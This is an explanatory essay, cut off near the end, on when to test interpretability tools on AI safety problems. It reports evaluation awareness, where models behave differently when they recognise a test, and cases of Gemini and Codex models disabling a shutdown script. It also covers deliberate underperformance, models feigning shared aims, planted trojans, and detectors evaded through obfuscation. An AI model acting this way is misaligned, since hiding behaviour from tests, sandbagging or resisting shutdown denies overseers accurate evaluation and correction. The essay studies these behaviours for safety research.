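# When to test interpretability tools on AI safety problems, and whether to use them in training

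## What interpretability tools are and why the timing of tests is disputed

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model produces its behaviour, often by examining the computations inside it. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Companies train these models with an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output scores well. Engineers do not write the resulting program and cannot simply read it afterwards. Developers can watch what a model does in thousands of trial conversations, but they cannot tell from this alone why it behaves that way or whether it would do the same in circumstances they have not tried.

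One worry in AI safety is that a model might have a hidden goal, or lie, but behave well while people are checking. Interpretability tools might expose such a model. Researchers disagree about when to test the tools on such problems, since both the tools and the models are still changing. They also disagree about whether developers should use the tools in training.

### Following one concept through the tools

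A safety evaluation puts a model into a staged situation and records what it does, assuming it would behave much the same in real use. That assumption fails if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it has already interfered with testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model remarked so often that it was in a test. Asking the model directly doesn't help much, because a question like "does this look like a test?" is itself a strong hint that it is one, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Researchers therefore look inside the model for the concept "this is a test".

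A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a long list of numbers, called activations, that every layer reads and updates. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and check whether inputs that share a concept lie in a common direction.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to activations in order to detect a concept. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They ran both through the model, subtracted the activations at the last token of the second from those of the first, and averaged the differences:

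$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(x_i^{\text{real}}) - a(x_i^{\text{test}})\right), \qquad s(x) = a(x)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of activations for prompt $x$ at one layer, $v$ is the direction that separates "real user" from "test", and $s(x)$ is the probe's score for a new prompt. A higher score means the activations look more like those for a real user and less like those for a test.

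In six open-weight models, this score separated real user requests from honesty-benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The probe picks up some signal, but 0.7 is some way short of reliable, and at several layers the probe did worse than chance. The models hardly ever mentioned a test in their output. A second model, acting as judge, scored at least 93.9% of each model's answers zero for such mentions, and the probe's score on a prompt barely predicted the judge's score.

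A probe can easily end up detecting the wrong thing. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained one in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests, then had another model rewrite ordinary requests in the format of benchmark questions. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests because it had learned to detect the benchmark format. When Devbunova retrained it on examples covering every combination of format and purpose, the error fell to 7.2%, though the final check was lenient because its prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. Heidari and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because their 16 pairs vary who the model is talking to, but the prompts on which they scored the probe still differ in format as well as purpose.

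The same direction can also change what the model does. A steering vector is a direction in activation space that researchers add or subtract while the model runs to strengthen or weaken a concept. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the "test" side, the judge's average score for talk of being tested rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

Weakening the concept is the more useful technique for safety, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its published account of its checks on that model, contains an example. Researchers gave the model 100 staged scenarios, each with an opportunity for misconduct such as deleting incriminating files. The model remarked on the test in over 80% of them and misbehaved in none. The researchers then subtracted directions related to testing or fiction, one at a time. The remarks became rarer in every case, and subtracting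 some of the directions led the model to misbehave in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Ten random directions of comparable strength produced no misbehaviour, which is evidence against the explanation that any sufficiently strong intervention would cause it. Anthropic acknowledges that the intervention may have degraded the model's reasoning somewhat.

Evaluation awareness may also not be a single capability to detect or weaken. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined how well 37 open models detect tests, whether the framing of a harmful request changed the answers of 35 models, and how interventions on activations affected a far smaller number of models. Only one of the 15 correlations between the experiments' results was statistically significant.

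Probes also find only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to list a model's concepts without anyone naming them beforehand. This is difficult because of superposition, which means that a model seems to store more concepts than it has numbers to store them in, so each number takes part in many concepts and means little alone. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a much longer list, almost all zeros, and to rebuild the original from it. Its training penalises poor rebuilding and too many non-zero entries. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, matches one concept, and they label it by looking at the text that activates it. Ten of the directions in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Anthropic noticed the first of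 these because its activation on such scenarios had grown during training.

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect. Nanda, Engels and colleagues, whose team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs, admit in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they do not know how to tell from a smaller error what an SAE is good for.

A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A circuit for the concept "this is a test" would show which components respond to cues such as an implausibly convenient chance to destroy evidence, where those cues combine, and how the result leads to a refusal. Anthropic had no such circuit for Sonnet 4.5 and left the search for one to later work.

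*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of research. One starts from a concept and looks for it in the network, as with the probe above. The other, reverse engineering, takes the network apart, describes what the parts do and then validates the description. Ambitious interpretability uses reverse engineering to aim for full or near-full understanding of the network. Pragmatic interpretability starts from a safety problem, uses whatever tool works and measures progress by results on concrete tasks. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that this approach has 30 to 60 full-time researchers.

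### Developing a tool, testing it, and training with it

People arguing about "using interpretability" often group together activities with quite different risks. Devbunova was doing development when she retrained the probe, because she aimed to improve the tool and measured success by how well it classified prompts. SAE researchers who work on reconstruction error are also doing development.

Testing a tool on a safety problem means using it to answer a safety question and checking whether the answer is right. The question might be whether a model has a hidden goal, whether a statement is a lie, or whether the model would behave as well if it did not treat the situation as a test. Testing does not change the model's weights. Steering leaves them unchanged too, and the original behaviour returns once researchers remove the steering vector.

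When a tool is used in training, its readings help shape the model's weights, for instance by lowering the model's score each time a lie detector fires. This might produce a model that lies less, or it might produce obfuscation, a change that keeps the unwanted behaviour but hides it from the detector. The detector stops firing in both cases, so people on all sides care about held-out checks, which are tests that developers keep out of training so that passing them remains independent evidence. The boundary between using a tool for testing and using it in training is not perfectly clear. A developer who never puts the detector into the training score, but repeatedly retrains the model until the detector stops firing, is also selecting for a model that doesn't set it off.

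It is perfectly consistent to want early testing and oppose training use, or to have the opposite pair of views.

### What a fair test needs

Interpretability results can look convincing but mean very little. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied the technique to a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, and got maps that were just as compelling.

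The remedy proposed there is to give the tool a task whose goal doesn't mention interpretability, such as "Make this model more honest". "Find the circuit for this behaviour" doesn't qualify, because only an interpretability method could succeed at it, and success would not show that the circuit was useful. Orgad, Barez and colleagues similarly argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field's findings should inform decisions outside interpretability, though they leave room for exploratory work that has no application yet.

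A test also needs a known answer. Nobody knows how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in situations it took to be real, so nobody can check whether 8–9% is the right figure. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models they train to have a known flaw. Devbunova describes one from Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently under evaluation and then found a direction whose removal suppressed the difference. In an auditing game, one team plants the flaw and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. These tests are less realistic, since a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

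A test also needs a baseline, a simpler method that the tool has to beat. Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment that meets all of these conditions. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer badly on purpose on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then tried to recover the lost accuracy. Steering along the direction of their test-detecting probe recovered less than 5% of it. The best SAE feature recovered 25%, and a feature for Japanese emoticons, which should have been irrelevant, recovered more than 20%. A short addition to the prompt, suggesting that the model was in real use, recovered 83%. Without that comparison, 25% might have looked like a modest success. The probe that recovered less than 5% had still done well as a detector, with an AUROC of 0.816 against 0.598 for counting special characters.

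Even people who insist on baselines can miss them. The researcher behind the saliency-map example helped develop a method to stop a classifier from using gender to infer a person's profession, and learned only later that deleting the gendered words from the text works about as well. In a follow-up, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, the same researcher concludes that standard machine-learning techniques are better suited to problems that show up readily in behaviour. That seems right, and it pushes interpretability towards hidden problems, where known answers are hardest to find.

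### The timing question

Suppose models that could do serious damage if they had hidden goals are still some years away. How much of that time should researchers spend testing their current interpretability tools on safety problems, and how much should they spend improving the tools first?

An early test may mislead because the tool fails where a mature version would have succeeded, or because it succeeds on a model unlike the dangerous ones. For example, Nayan and colleagues focused their work on internal mechanisms on two small models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters (weights), partly because SAEs for those models already existed. In their comparison, models of up to 2 billion parameters could barely distinguish a test from real use. In June 2026, however, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5, could largely distinguish the two, though with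 only modest effects on behaviour so far. Newer models may also differ in how much of their reasoning they write down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps in its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.

A late test uses the right model but leaves little time to respond if the tool fails. Researchers would have to find out why it failed, build and test a better one, and persuade companies to adopt it. Lindsey describes research expected to affect safety work within 6 to 18 months as medium-term.

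Capabilities are moving quickly on that scale. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. By 19 November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was discussing its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *AI #195*, where he also said that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. A week later, in *AI #196*, he reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

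Four positions recur in the debate, and one person can hold several. Nanda, for example, argues for testing now, but Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, says Nanda no longer sees a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

- Test now: results on concrete tasks, including proxy tasks that stand in for later safety goals, are what keep researchers from fooling themselves.
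- Understand first: the large gains will come from deep scientific theory, which Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, thinks AI urgently needs, and a demand for early results draws people away from it.
- Too late to rely on: in the race between interpretability and capabilities that Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, describes, the tools will probably not be dependable by the time they are needed.
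- Keep out of training: a model that trains against a detector may learn to evade it, and its developers would then lose an independent check.

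## The case for testing on safety problems now

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made an early version of this case in February 2023 in *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, the first post in a twelve-part series. Researchers had written thousands of interpretability papers by then, but Casper complained that engineers working on real systems hardly used the resulting tools. He saw AI safety as fundamentally an engineering problem, so he wanted researchers to judge a tool by what an engineer could do with it.

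### What an engineer would accept as evidence

Casper illustrates his standard with a single neuron, one small unit of a network that classifies photographs. A researcher generates an image that strongly activates the neuron. The image looks like a dog, which gives her only a hypothesis. She then runs photographs through the network and finds that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other things. This is stronger evidence, but the neuron might still be doing something more complicated that happens to correlate with dogs. Finally, she removes the neuron, and the network can no longer recognise dogs, even in unfamiliar kinds of picture, but handles everything else as well as before. Only this last result satisfies Casper, because the researcher can now use her interpretation to control the model. He would also accept a correct prediction about how a model will treat unfamiliar inputs,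 or a simpler program that can replace part of the network.

To see how often researchers met this standard, Casper looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title that was accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. He found four, and he judged that none of them connected its method to anything of practical value. Four papers is a tiny sample, and one was a theory paper that wasn't meant to offer a tool.

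He and his colleagues also ran their own test. They planted 12 trojans, hidden triggers that cause misclassification, in an image classifier. They then gave people the output of nine interpretability tools and asked them to pick each trigger from a list of options. Even with the better tools, people chose correctly less than half the time on average, though they did best with all nine together. Researchers could at least see from the scores which tools deserved more work.

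The second post, *EIS II*, contains a parable based on a real failure. In 2015, Google's image software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines Alice, a skilled interpretability researcher who traces the neurons involved and supports her explanation with five types of evidence. When someone edits the model as her explanation suggests, the model starts to label gorillas as humans. Another character, Bob, knows nothing about neural networks. He looks at the training data, notices how few Black people it contains and suggests retraining on a more representative set, which mostly fixes the problem. Casper concludes that researchers should not judge interpretability tools by a more lenient standard than other methods.

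The story is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often Bob wins. One reader commented that Google's actual fix, at least until 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. Another objected that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their promise, and that it was right to treat them gently. That seems a good reason not to abandon a technology the first time it loses a comparison, but people who want to improve it still need the comparison to know how far behind it is.

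Casper doubts the value of basic interpretability research but doesn't claim it is useless. In an interview on the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2023), he said he had no theoretical argument against it. He was doubtful because deep learning has advanced mostly by experiment, and because people had been making the same hopeful claims for basic interpretability research since about 2017 without, in his view, any remarkable progress.

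### Fair fights and the SHIFT example

Sam Marks, the researcher behind the saliency-map example, made this argument more precise in 2025. He worries that an interpretability finding may be illusory, as those maps were, or true but unimportant. If somebody discovered that GPT-2, an early language model, stores the phrase "tough luck" as a list of numbers 0.001% larger than it should be, nobody could do anything with that finding.

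Researchers can find it hard to tell how important their own field's findings are. Marks compares interpretability with neuroscience, though he admits he knows little about neuroscience. Some neuroscientists have long hoped for a reliable truth serum, and the field has presumably made some progress towards one, but as far as he knows, no serum based on neuroscience works better than alcohol. The field might be a few insights away from a reliable serum, or nowhere near one.

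His remedy is to use the finding to solve a problem, even a toy problem, better than any method that doesn't use interpretability. An illusory insight should fail when someone relies on it, and an unimportant one shouldn't help with anything. The comparison has to be fair, with the same resources available to the rival methods. For example, if a tool for making a model more honest uses a set of honest and dishonest statements, the researchers should also try asking the model to be honest, showing it some of the statements in the prompt, and training it on them.

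Marks had tried to meet this standard with a method called SHIFT. The task was to train a classifier that infers a person's profession from a short biography without relying on gender. In the labelled examples, gender and profession matched perfectly, as if every nurse were a woman and every professor a man, so a classifier could score equally well by learning either one. The usual ways to remove a misleading cue require examples in which the cue and the right answer differ, and the task did not allow these. Marks and his colleagues relied on human judgement instead. They inspected the features inside the model, switched off those that seemed related to gender, and trained the classifier on what remained. They could think of only one reasonable baseline, a network that has to represent each input in terms of concepts chosen by people and classify it from those alone.

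They had missed the word-deletion baseline mentioned in the previous section. Marks points out that deleting words would obviously fail on similar tasks where the cue doesn't depend on particular words. But SHIFT might fail on those tasks too, and he says he'll worry that it is only an elaborate way of deleting words until someone finds a task where SHIFT works and deletion doesn't.

So a method that beats the existing baselines can later lose to a better one. I still think the episode supports Marks's standard, because anyone could check the claim by building a profession classifier another way. If the researchers had claimed only to have found the model's circuit for gender, there would have been no obvious alternative method to compare it with.

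Marks also argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, then vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. I think this is the main point of disagreement between testing now and understanding first. If he is right, a tool that keeps failing today will probably disappoint later too. But some safety goals may be out of reach until the tools pass a certain threshold. For instance, ruling out a hidden goal might require a nearly complete account of the model, in which case a failure with today's partial tools would be weak evidence about mature ones.

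Marks puts only about 35% of interpretability's expected value in finding problems that nobody anticipated. He expects more value from cases where developers know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model might report what it believes or what it expects the human to believe, and the two produce the same answers whenever the human is right. A commenter doubted that such cases would come up often in practice if developers worked as hard on their data as on interpretability.

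### Google DeepMind's procedure

In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team had been prominent in pursuing that goal, so the change attracted a lot of attention. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains how the team now chooses and runs its projects.

Researchers on a focused project first explain how their work could help the arrival of AGI go well. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Based on this explanation, the researchers pick an intermediate goal that would matter if they reached it, which the team calls a North Star. Since the models they are worried about don't exist yet, they then choose a proxy task that they can attempt on current models. The team judges a proxy task by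 whether success would make the researchers more confident that they had made progress towards the North Star. The team thinks lower reconstruction error in an SAE fails this test.

One of the team's examples is a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, who wanted better control over fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new examples. Training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that developers cannot realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in training. The North Star was to control what the model learns despite such a cue. For the proxy task, they fine-tuned a model on data with a misleading cue in every example and tried, without changing the data, to stop the model from learning the cue. They went through several failed ideas and several datasets before they succeeded by deleting the directions for the unwanted concepts from the model's activations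 during fine-tuning. SHIFT was meant to solve a similar problem, but here the interpretability tool affects training, which raises the separate dispute about held-out checks.

Once researchers have a proxy task, the team tells them to start with the simplest methods, a rule it calls method minimalism. They should try changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, steering, probes, and prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer (for example, "My secret plan is") and letting the model continue. They should develop something new only when these fail. The team thinks interpretability researchers, itself included, are drawn to sophisticated techniques for the intellectual satisfaction. Complex methods are also harder to use on the largest models, where experiments are slow and every added component can introduce bugs.

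The team also accepts curiosity-driven exploration without a proxy task, provided researchers start somewhere likely to resemble important aspects of future systems and set a time limit, ideally about two weeks. When the time is up, they should look for an objective task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should move on or extend the deadline, at most once. The confirmation shouldn't depend on interpretability concepts. For example, "this feature seems to represent being tested" is weaker evidence than "steering with this vector makes the model blackmail people more often".

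Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin's project shows how this can work. They compared a reasoning model, trained to think at length before answering, with the base model it was trained from. They measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. The predictions were mostly similar, with large differences concentrated at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait" themselves, the base model was decent at backtracking. They guessed that the base model already had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model generated the text and the reasoning model only determined when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They thought of this task after they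 had the insight, so researchers can follow the procedure without knowing the application in advance.

Even people who want practical results disagree about how closely researchers should stick to objective tasks. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds such tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way. Researchers on one project he supervised started with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found something interesting. The DeepMind team thinks this approach works for Lindsey because his researchers have unusually good judgement and are among the first to look inside each new frontier model, where there are plenty of easy discoveries to make. The two-week limit is a rule of thumb from the DeepMind team's own experience, and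 the team offers no comparison of projects with and without it.

### Shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best illustration of method minimalism is a case in which a model seemed to resist being switched off. The model worked through mathematics problems on a computer, running a command to get each new one. Its instructions warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for another problem before finishing them all. The model sometimes disabled the script that carried out the shutdown, occasionally even when the instructions explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

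Some people would see this as an early sign of a drive for self-preservation, and the team wanted to know whether it was that or something harmless. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda explains why such questions matter. Suppose developers catch a model writing a serious security flaw into the code that monitors it. The model might just be confused, and Nanda doesn't expect a proper response unless somebody can make a rigorous case for what happened and why.

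Examining the activations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, would have been expensive, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought. The model seemed to them to be confused by conflicting instructions. It couldn't both finish the problems and comply with the shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. To test this explanation, they added to the prompt that shutdown takes absolute precedence over everything else. Gemini then complied every time, and the researchers ended their investigation.

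I find the explanation plausible, but the experiment doesn't quite settle it, because a model with a weak preference for staying switched on might also obey such a blunt instruction. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified prompt. The DeepMind team suspects that these models treat the script as a coding puzzle, but it couldn't investigate because the models are closed.

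Simple methods worked here, which fits the advice in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, since disabling a shutdown script is highly visible misbehaviour. The case is good evidence that researchers should ask safety questions about current models, but much weaker evidence about interpretability tools that work on activations, because nobody used one.

The team stopped without checking whether a probe or an SAE would have led them to the same answer. They already had a fairly convincing answer to compare against, so this would have been a useful test of those tools on a real frontier model. Such tests will matter more if chains of thought become less informative, because researchers could then no longer count on reading the answer there.

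### Which reasons depend on short timelines

The most obvious reason to test now is that there may not be much time. Casper gave Filan this reason first, saying that if powerful AI might arrive soon, many people should be working on tools that engineers can apply. The DeepMind team thinks AGI within two to five years is likely enough that it particularly values work that would produce results in that window. It considers those scenarios the most important to influence, and they are also the ones in which today's models are the best stand-ins for dangerous future models. The team accepts that someone confident of very long timelines will feel less urgency.

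The argument from feedback does not depend on timelines in this way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that research with frequent checks against reality makes more progress for the same effort, even if AGI is 20 years away. Casper likewise told Filan that researchers who only explore get poor feedback on whether they are making progress. The team learned this from its SAE work in 2024. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year, when the team was trying to improve its reconstruction metrics, and far more once it asked what the technique could do. The argument is weakest where it assumes that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, each with a result that researchers can check. Someone who thinks great theories come all at once will reject that premise, however far away they think AGI is.

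Casper and the DeepMind team also argue from how researchers are divided across the field. Casper thought in 2023 that most interpretability researchers in AI safety were working on basic understanding, and he wanted to move the field towards the middle. The DeepMind team makes a similar claim about where an additional researcher would do the most good, though it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded. This argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, but it weakens as more researchers follow it.

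The team gives further reasons for changing course in 2025 in particular, one of which is disappointment with the ambitious programme. SAEs still leave substantial errors in their reconstructions. When researchers remove one component of a model, other components compensate, so it is hard to learn from the removal what that component did. And much of what matters now happens over long chains of thought and many actions, which existing techniques handle badly. The team doesn't rule out that the ambitious programme could succeed with more time and investment, so the weight of this reason depends partly on how much time there is.

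The other reason is that models are now worth testing. Researchers had theorised for years that a model might behave differently under evaluation, but they saw only minor signs of it before 2025. Current models also exploit flaws in their training tasks and sometimes pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers have also become better at building model organisms, for instance by training a model on invented documents that give it a hidden goal. None of this depends on when AGI will arrive, but it suggests that testing some of these problems earlier would have been premature. The team still recommends waiting where the available proxy tasks are very poor. For example, it considers detecting deception in models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words extremely important, but doesn't know enough about what such models will look like to study the problem productively.

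### Overfitting, breakthroughs and unfamiliar systems

Researchers who aim at a proxy task may solve only the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. The team's example is a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark made up of such thoughts but miss a model that deceives more subtly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers challenge their own results, test on different data, and adjust or replace the proxy when it no longer tracks the North Star.

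That is sensible advice, but nobody can check a proxy directly against a model that doesn't exist. This is harder still because the team prefers to study real behaviour in frontier models rather than toy models and model organisms, which may have artificial quirks that don't generalise. With real behaviour, researchers usually have no known answer to check their results against, so they often have to give up either realism or certainty.

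A second objection is that the most valuable discoveries come from undirected work, and that a two-week limit would prevent them. The team says this might be true, and its members disagree about how much undirected work there should be. They want some of the field to continue with it, but they argue that researchers already do more of it than its value justifies because they enjoy it, and that too many persist for months with unproductive ideas. They also say the deadline is a time to decide consciously whether to continue, and they accept longer periods for work such as designing new kinds of network.

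One commenter objected to this reply, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. I don't think examples of a few famous scientists can settle this, because we rarely hear about the researchers who followed their curiosity for years and found nothing. Leo Gao published a fuller defence of the ambitious approach the same month.

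The third objection is that future AI may be so unlike current language models that lessons from them won't transfer. The team replies that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably look fairly similar to current ones. It adds that the objection would count against nearly all empirical safety research. Basic science has the same problem, it says, since much interpretability work doesn't transfer between kinds of network. The first point depends on short timelines. Someone who expects AGI in 30 years has less reason to think it will resemble Gemini, and the team concedes that foundational research may look more attractive on that view. Even then, the team would favour problems that have stayed relevant across many kinds of network, such as superposition.

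### Improving a metric without understanding the model

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, accepts that both understanding and practical results matter but doubts that a field can keep track of both. Researchers can improve a metric, such as the rate of deception, without learning anything real about how a model works, and vice versa. The author fears that the metric will become the only recognised form of progress because it is easier to read. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum applies this argument to NLAs, tools that describe a model's activations in words. The author thinks NLAs fail by both standards, because researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the tool may invent the thoughts it is supposed to report. The author wants researchers to commit to one goal or the other.

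The DeepMind team had anticipated part of this critique. It argues that a proxy task can itself measure understanding, because researchers can derive a prediction from their explanation and test it. The clarified prompt in the shutdown case and the hybrid reasoning model were both tests of this kind. But the critique fits the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather well. The team presents the steering as a success even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. It also acknowledges that the vector might in principle have contained concepts related to misbehaviour itself, in which case the metric would have changed for the wrong reason, though it doesn't think this happened. Here a lack of understanding makes the metric harder to trust, so understanding and task performance are harder to separate than the critic's advice to choose one suggests.

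Orgad and colleagues' 2026 position paper proposes a broader standard than DeepMind's. It calls work actionable if it informs decisions outside interpretability that people would not have made otherwise. SHIFT deserves less credit under a strict reading of this standard, because a developer could have built a similar classifier by deleting words. The goal need not concern safety. For example, work that helps a doctor learn whether an AI diagnosis relies on clinically relevant features would count.

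They assess work on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers describe the action, from a vague remark that a finding "could inform safety research" to a full specification. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. Early research on circuits scores low on both, but the paper defends it because later researchers built on it. One example that scores high on both is a study by Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players. In a later post in his series, Casper called it perhaps the most impressive interpretability research to date. The study also does well on both of the critic's measures, because the players learned something new about chess, which they could do only if the researchers had found something real in the program.

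Such examples are rare, and Orgad and colleagues blame much of this on incentives. Reviewers accept papers for new methods without asking for an application, and may dismiss an application as mere engineering. At a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. The tools also face strong competition. Prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed interpretability methods in AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models.

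Access is another obstacle, because most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, and the powerful models that motivate much of the safety research are often proprietary. Academics who adopt the DeepMind procedure may therefore have to run their proxy tasks on weaker open models. Even a team at Google could not inspect OpenAI's Codex to find out why it kept disabling the shutdown script.

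## The case for deeper understanding before application

Even with full access to Codex, the DeepMind team would have had to decide whether to believe its tools' results. Some researchers think nobody understands neural networks well enough yet to make that judgment, and that testing current tools on safety problems wastes effort that should go into the underlying science. Chris Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) set out the hopes behind this view more than two years before the DeepMind team changed course.

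### Foundations first

Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes his team's work on superposition as a foundation for later tools. He admits that it looks like a strange place to start, since researchers worried about lying could simply look for lying, while his team studied individual features and circuits without any theory of the whole network. But he thinks people who start from a concept and search for it are easily misled, because a network computes so many things that some will correlate with almost any plausible guess.

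He gives the example of an image classifier that contains a dog-head detector. The layer just before the detector contains only separate features for snouts, fur, eyes and so on. But a researcher who trains a probe on that layer will seem to find a dog-head detector there too, because snouts and fur together predict a dog's head very accurately. Her probe classifies the photographs correctly but misleads her about how the network works. A lie detector could have the same flaw: if it responded to things that usually accompany a lie, it would miss a lie told without them.

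Devbunova's first probe, which detected the benchmark format instead of the test, is a real case of this. But she found the error and largely fixed it with better examples, without needing a circuit. Searching from the concept down can work if somebody guesses what the probe might be confusing with the concept, but Olah wants a method that doesn't depend on that guess.

He argues that if a circuit is small enough, claims about its behaviour become mathematical questions. Such claims cover far less than researchers want to know about a model, so he expects them to work mostly with larger concepts and use circuits to check that work. Programmers similarly rarely think about the machine instructions their code compiles to, but they can inspect them when something seems wrong.

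A large model may have far more features than a person could read, so the plan also relies on finding some order among them. Olah points to families of similar features, such as detectors for the same shape at different angles. Most of his examples come from image classifiers because superposition had made comparable structure much harder to find in language models. SAEs have been the main attempt to overcome that obstacle, and the DeepMind team's disappointment with them suggests that this basic work is still far from finished.

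The eventual safety goal of this programme is for developers to be able to say that a model will never lie. This is unusually demanding because machine learning normally works with averages, and a low average rate of lying doesn't rule out a lie in one rare and important situation. Olah suggests that researchers might be able to enumerate a complete set of features and so make claims about everything a model might do, though he calls the idea vague and highly speculative. If he is right, the benefits may not arrive gradually, because a list of nine-tenths of the features can't support the claim that a model will never lie.

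### Debuggers and lasting fixes

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended this programme after the DeepMind team changed course. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote the essay as a personal opinion.

Gao's first argument is a comparison with debugging software. A programmer can look for a bug by adding lines that print values, but each run gives her only a few clues, which may be confusing or misleading, so she needs many runs. With a debugger, she can stop the program and inspect what it is doing, and she often discovers at once that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks a mechanistic understanding of a model would help most when several explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming.

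In the shutdown case, someone who could read Gemini's computation might be able to tell whether the model was confused or had a weak preference for staying switched on. One commenter on Gao's essay replied that a plan for building a good debugger would look quite different from a plan for fully understanding networks. That seems right, since programmers routinely use debuggers on programs that no single person fully understands.

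Gao also argues that understanding stays useful longer than a fix does. He expects AGI to look very different from current models. If developers change a model until it behaves well but don't know why the change worked, they can't tell when the fix will stop working. He compares this to fixing a broken program by switching vaguely relevant settings on and off. Developers who understand the fix have a better chance of predicting which changes to the model would break the fix.

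This argument depends on whether the understanding itself carries over to new models. The DeepMind team doubts that it does for much existing work. Olah calls this the question of universality. If different networks learn the same features, researchers could eventually compile something like a periodic table of them. If they don't, researchers will have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

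### Measuring understanding directly

The DeepMind team's strongest argument for proxy tasks was that researchers need feedback. Gao agrees, but he thinks ambitious interpretability already has good ways to measure progress without an outside application, and he describes two.

One measures the quality of a feature's explanation. Suppose researchers think a feature activates on words about the sea. They use the explanation alone to predict how strongly the feature should activate on each token of new text. They then put the predicted activations into the model in place of the real ones and see how much worse the model gets at its usual job of predicting text:

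$$\Delta = L(\hat{a}) - L(a)$$

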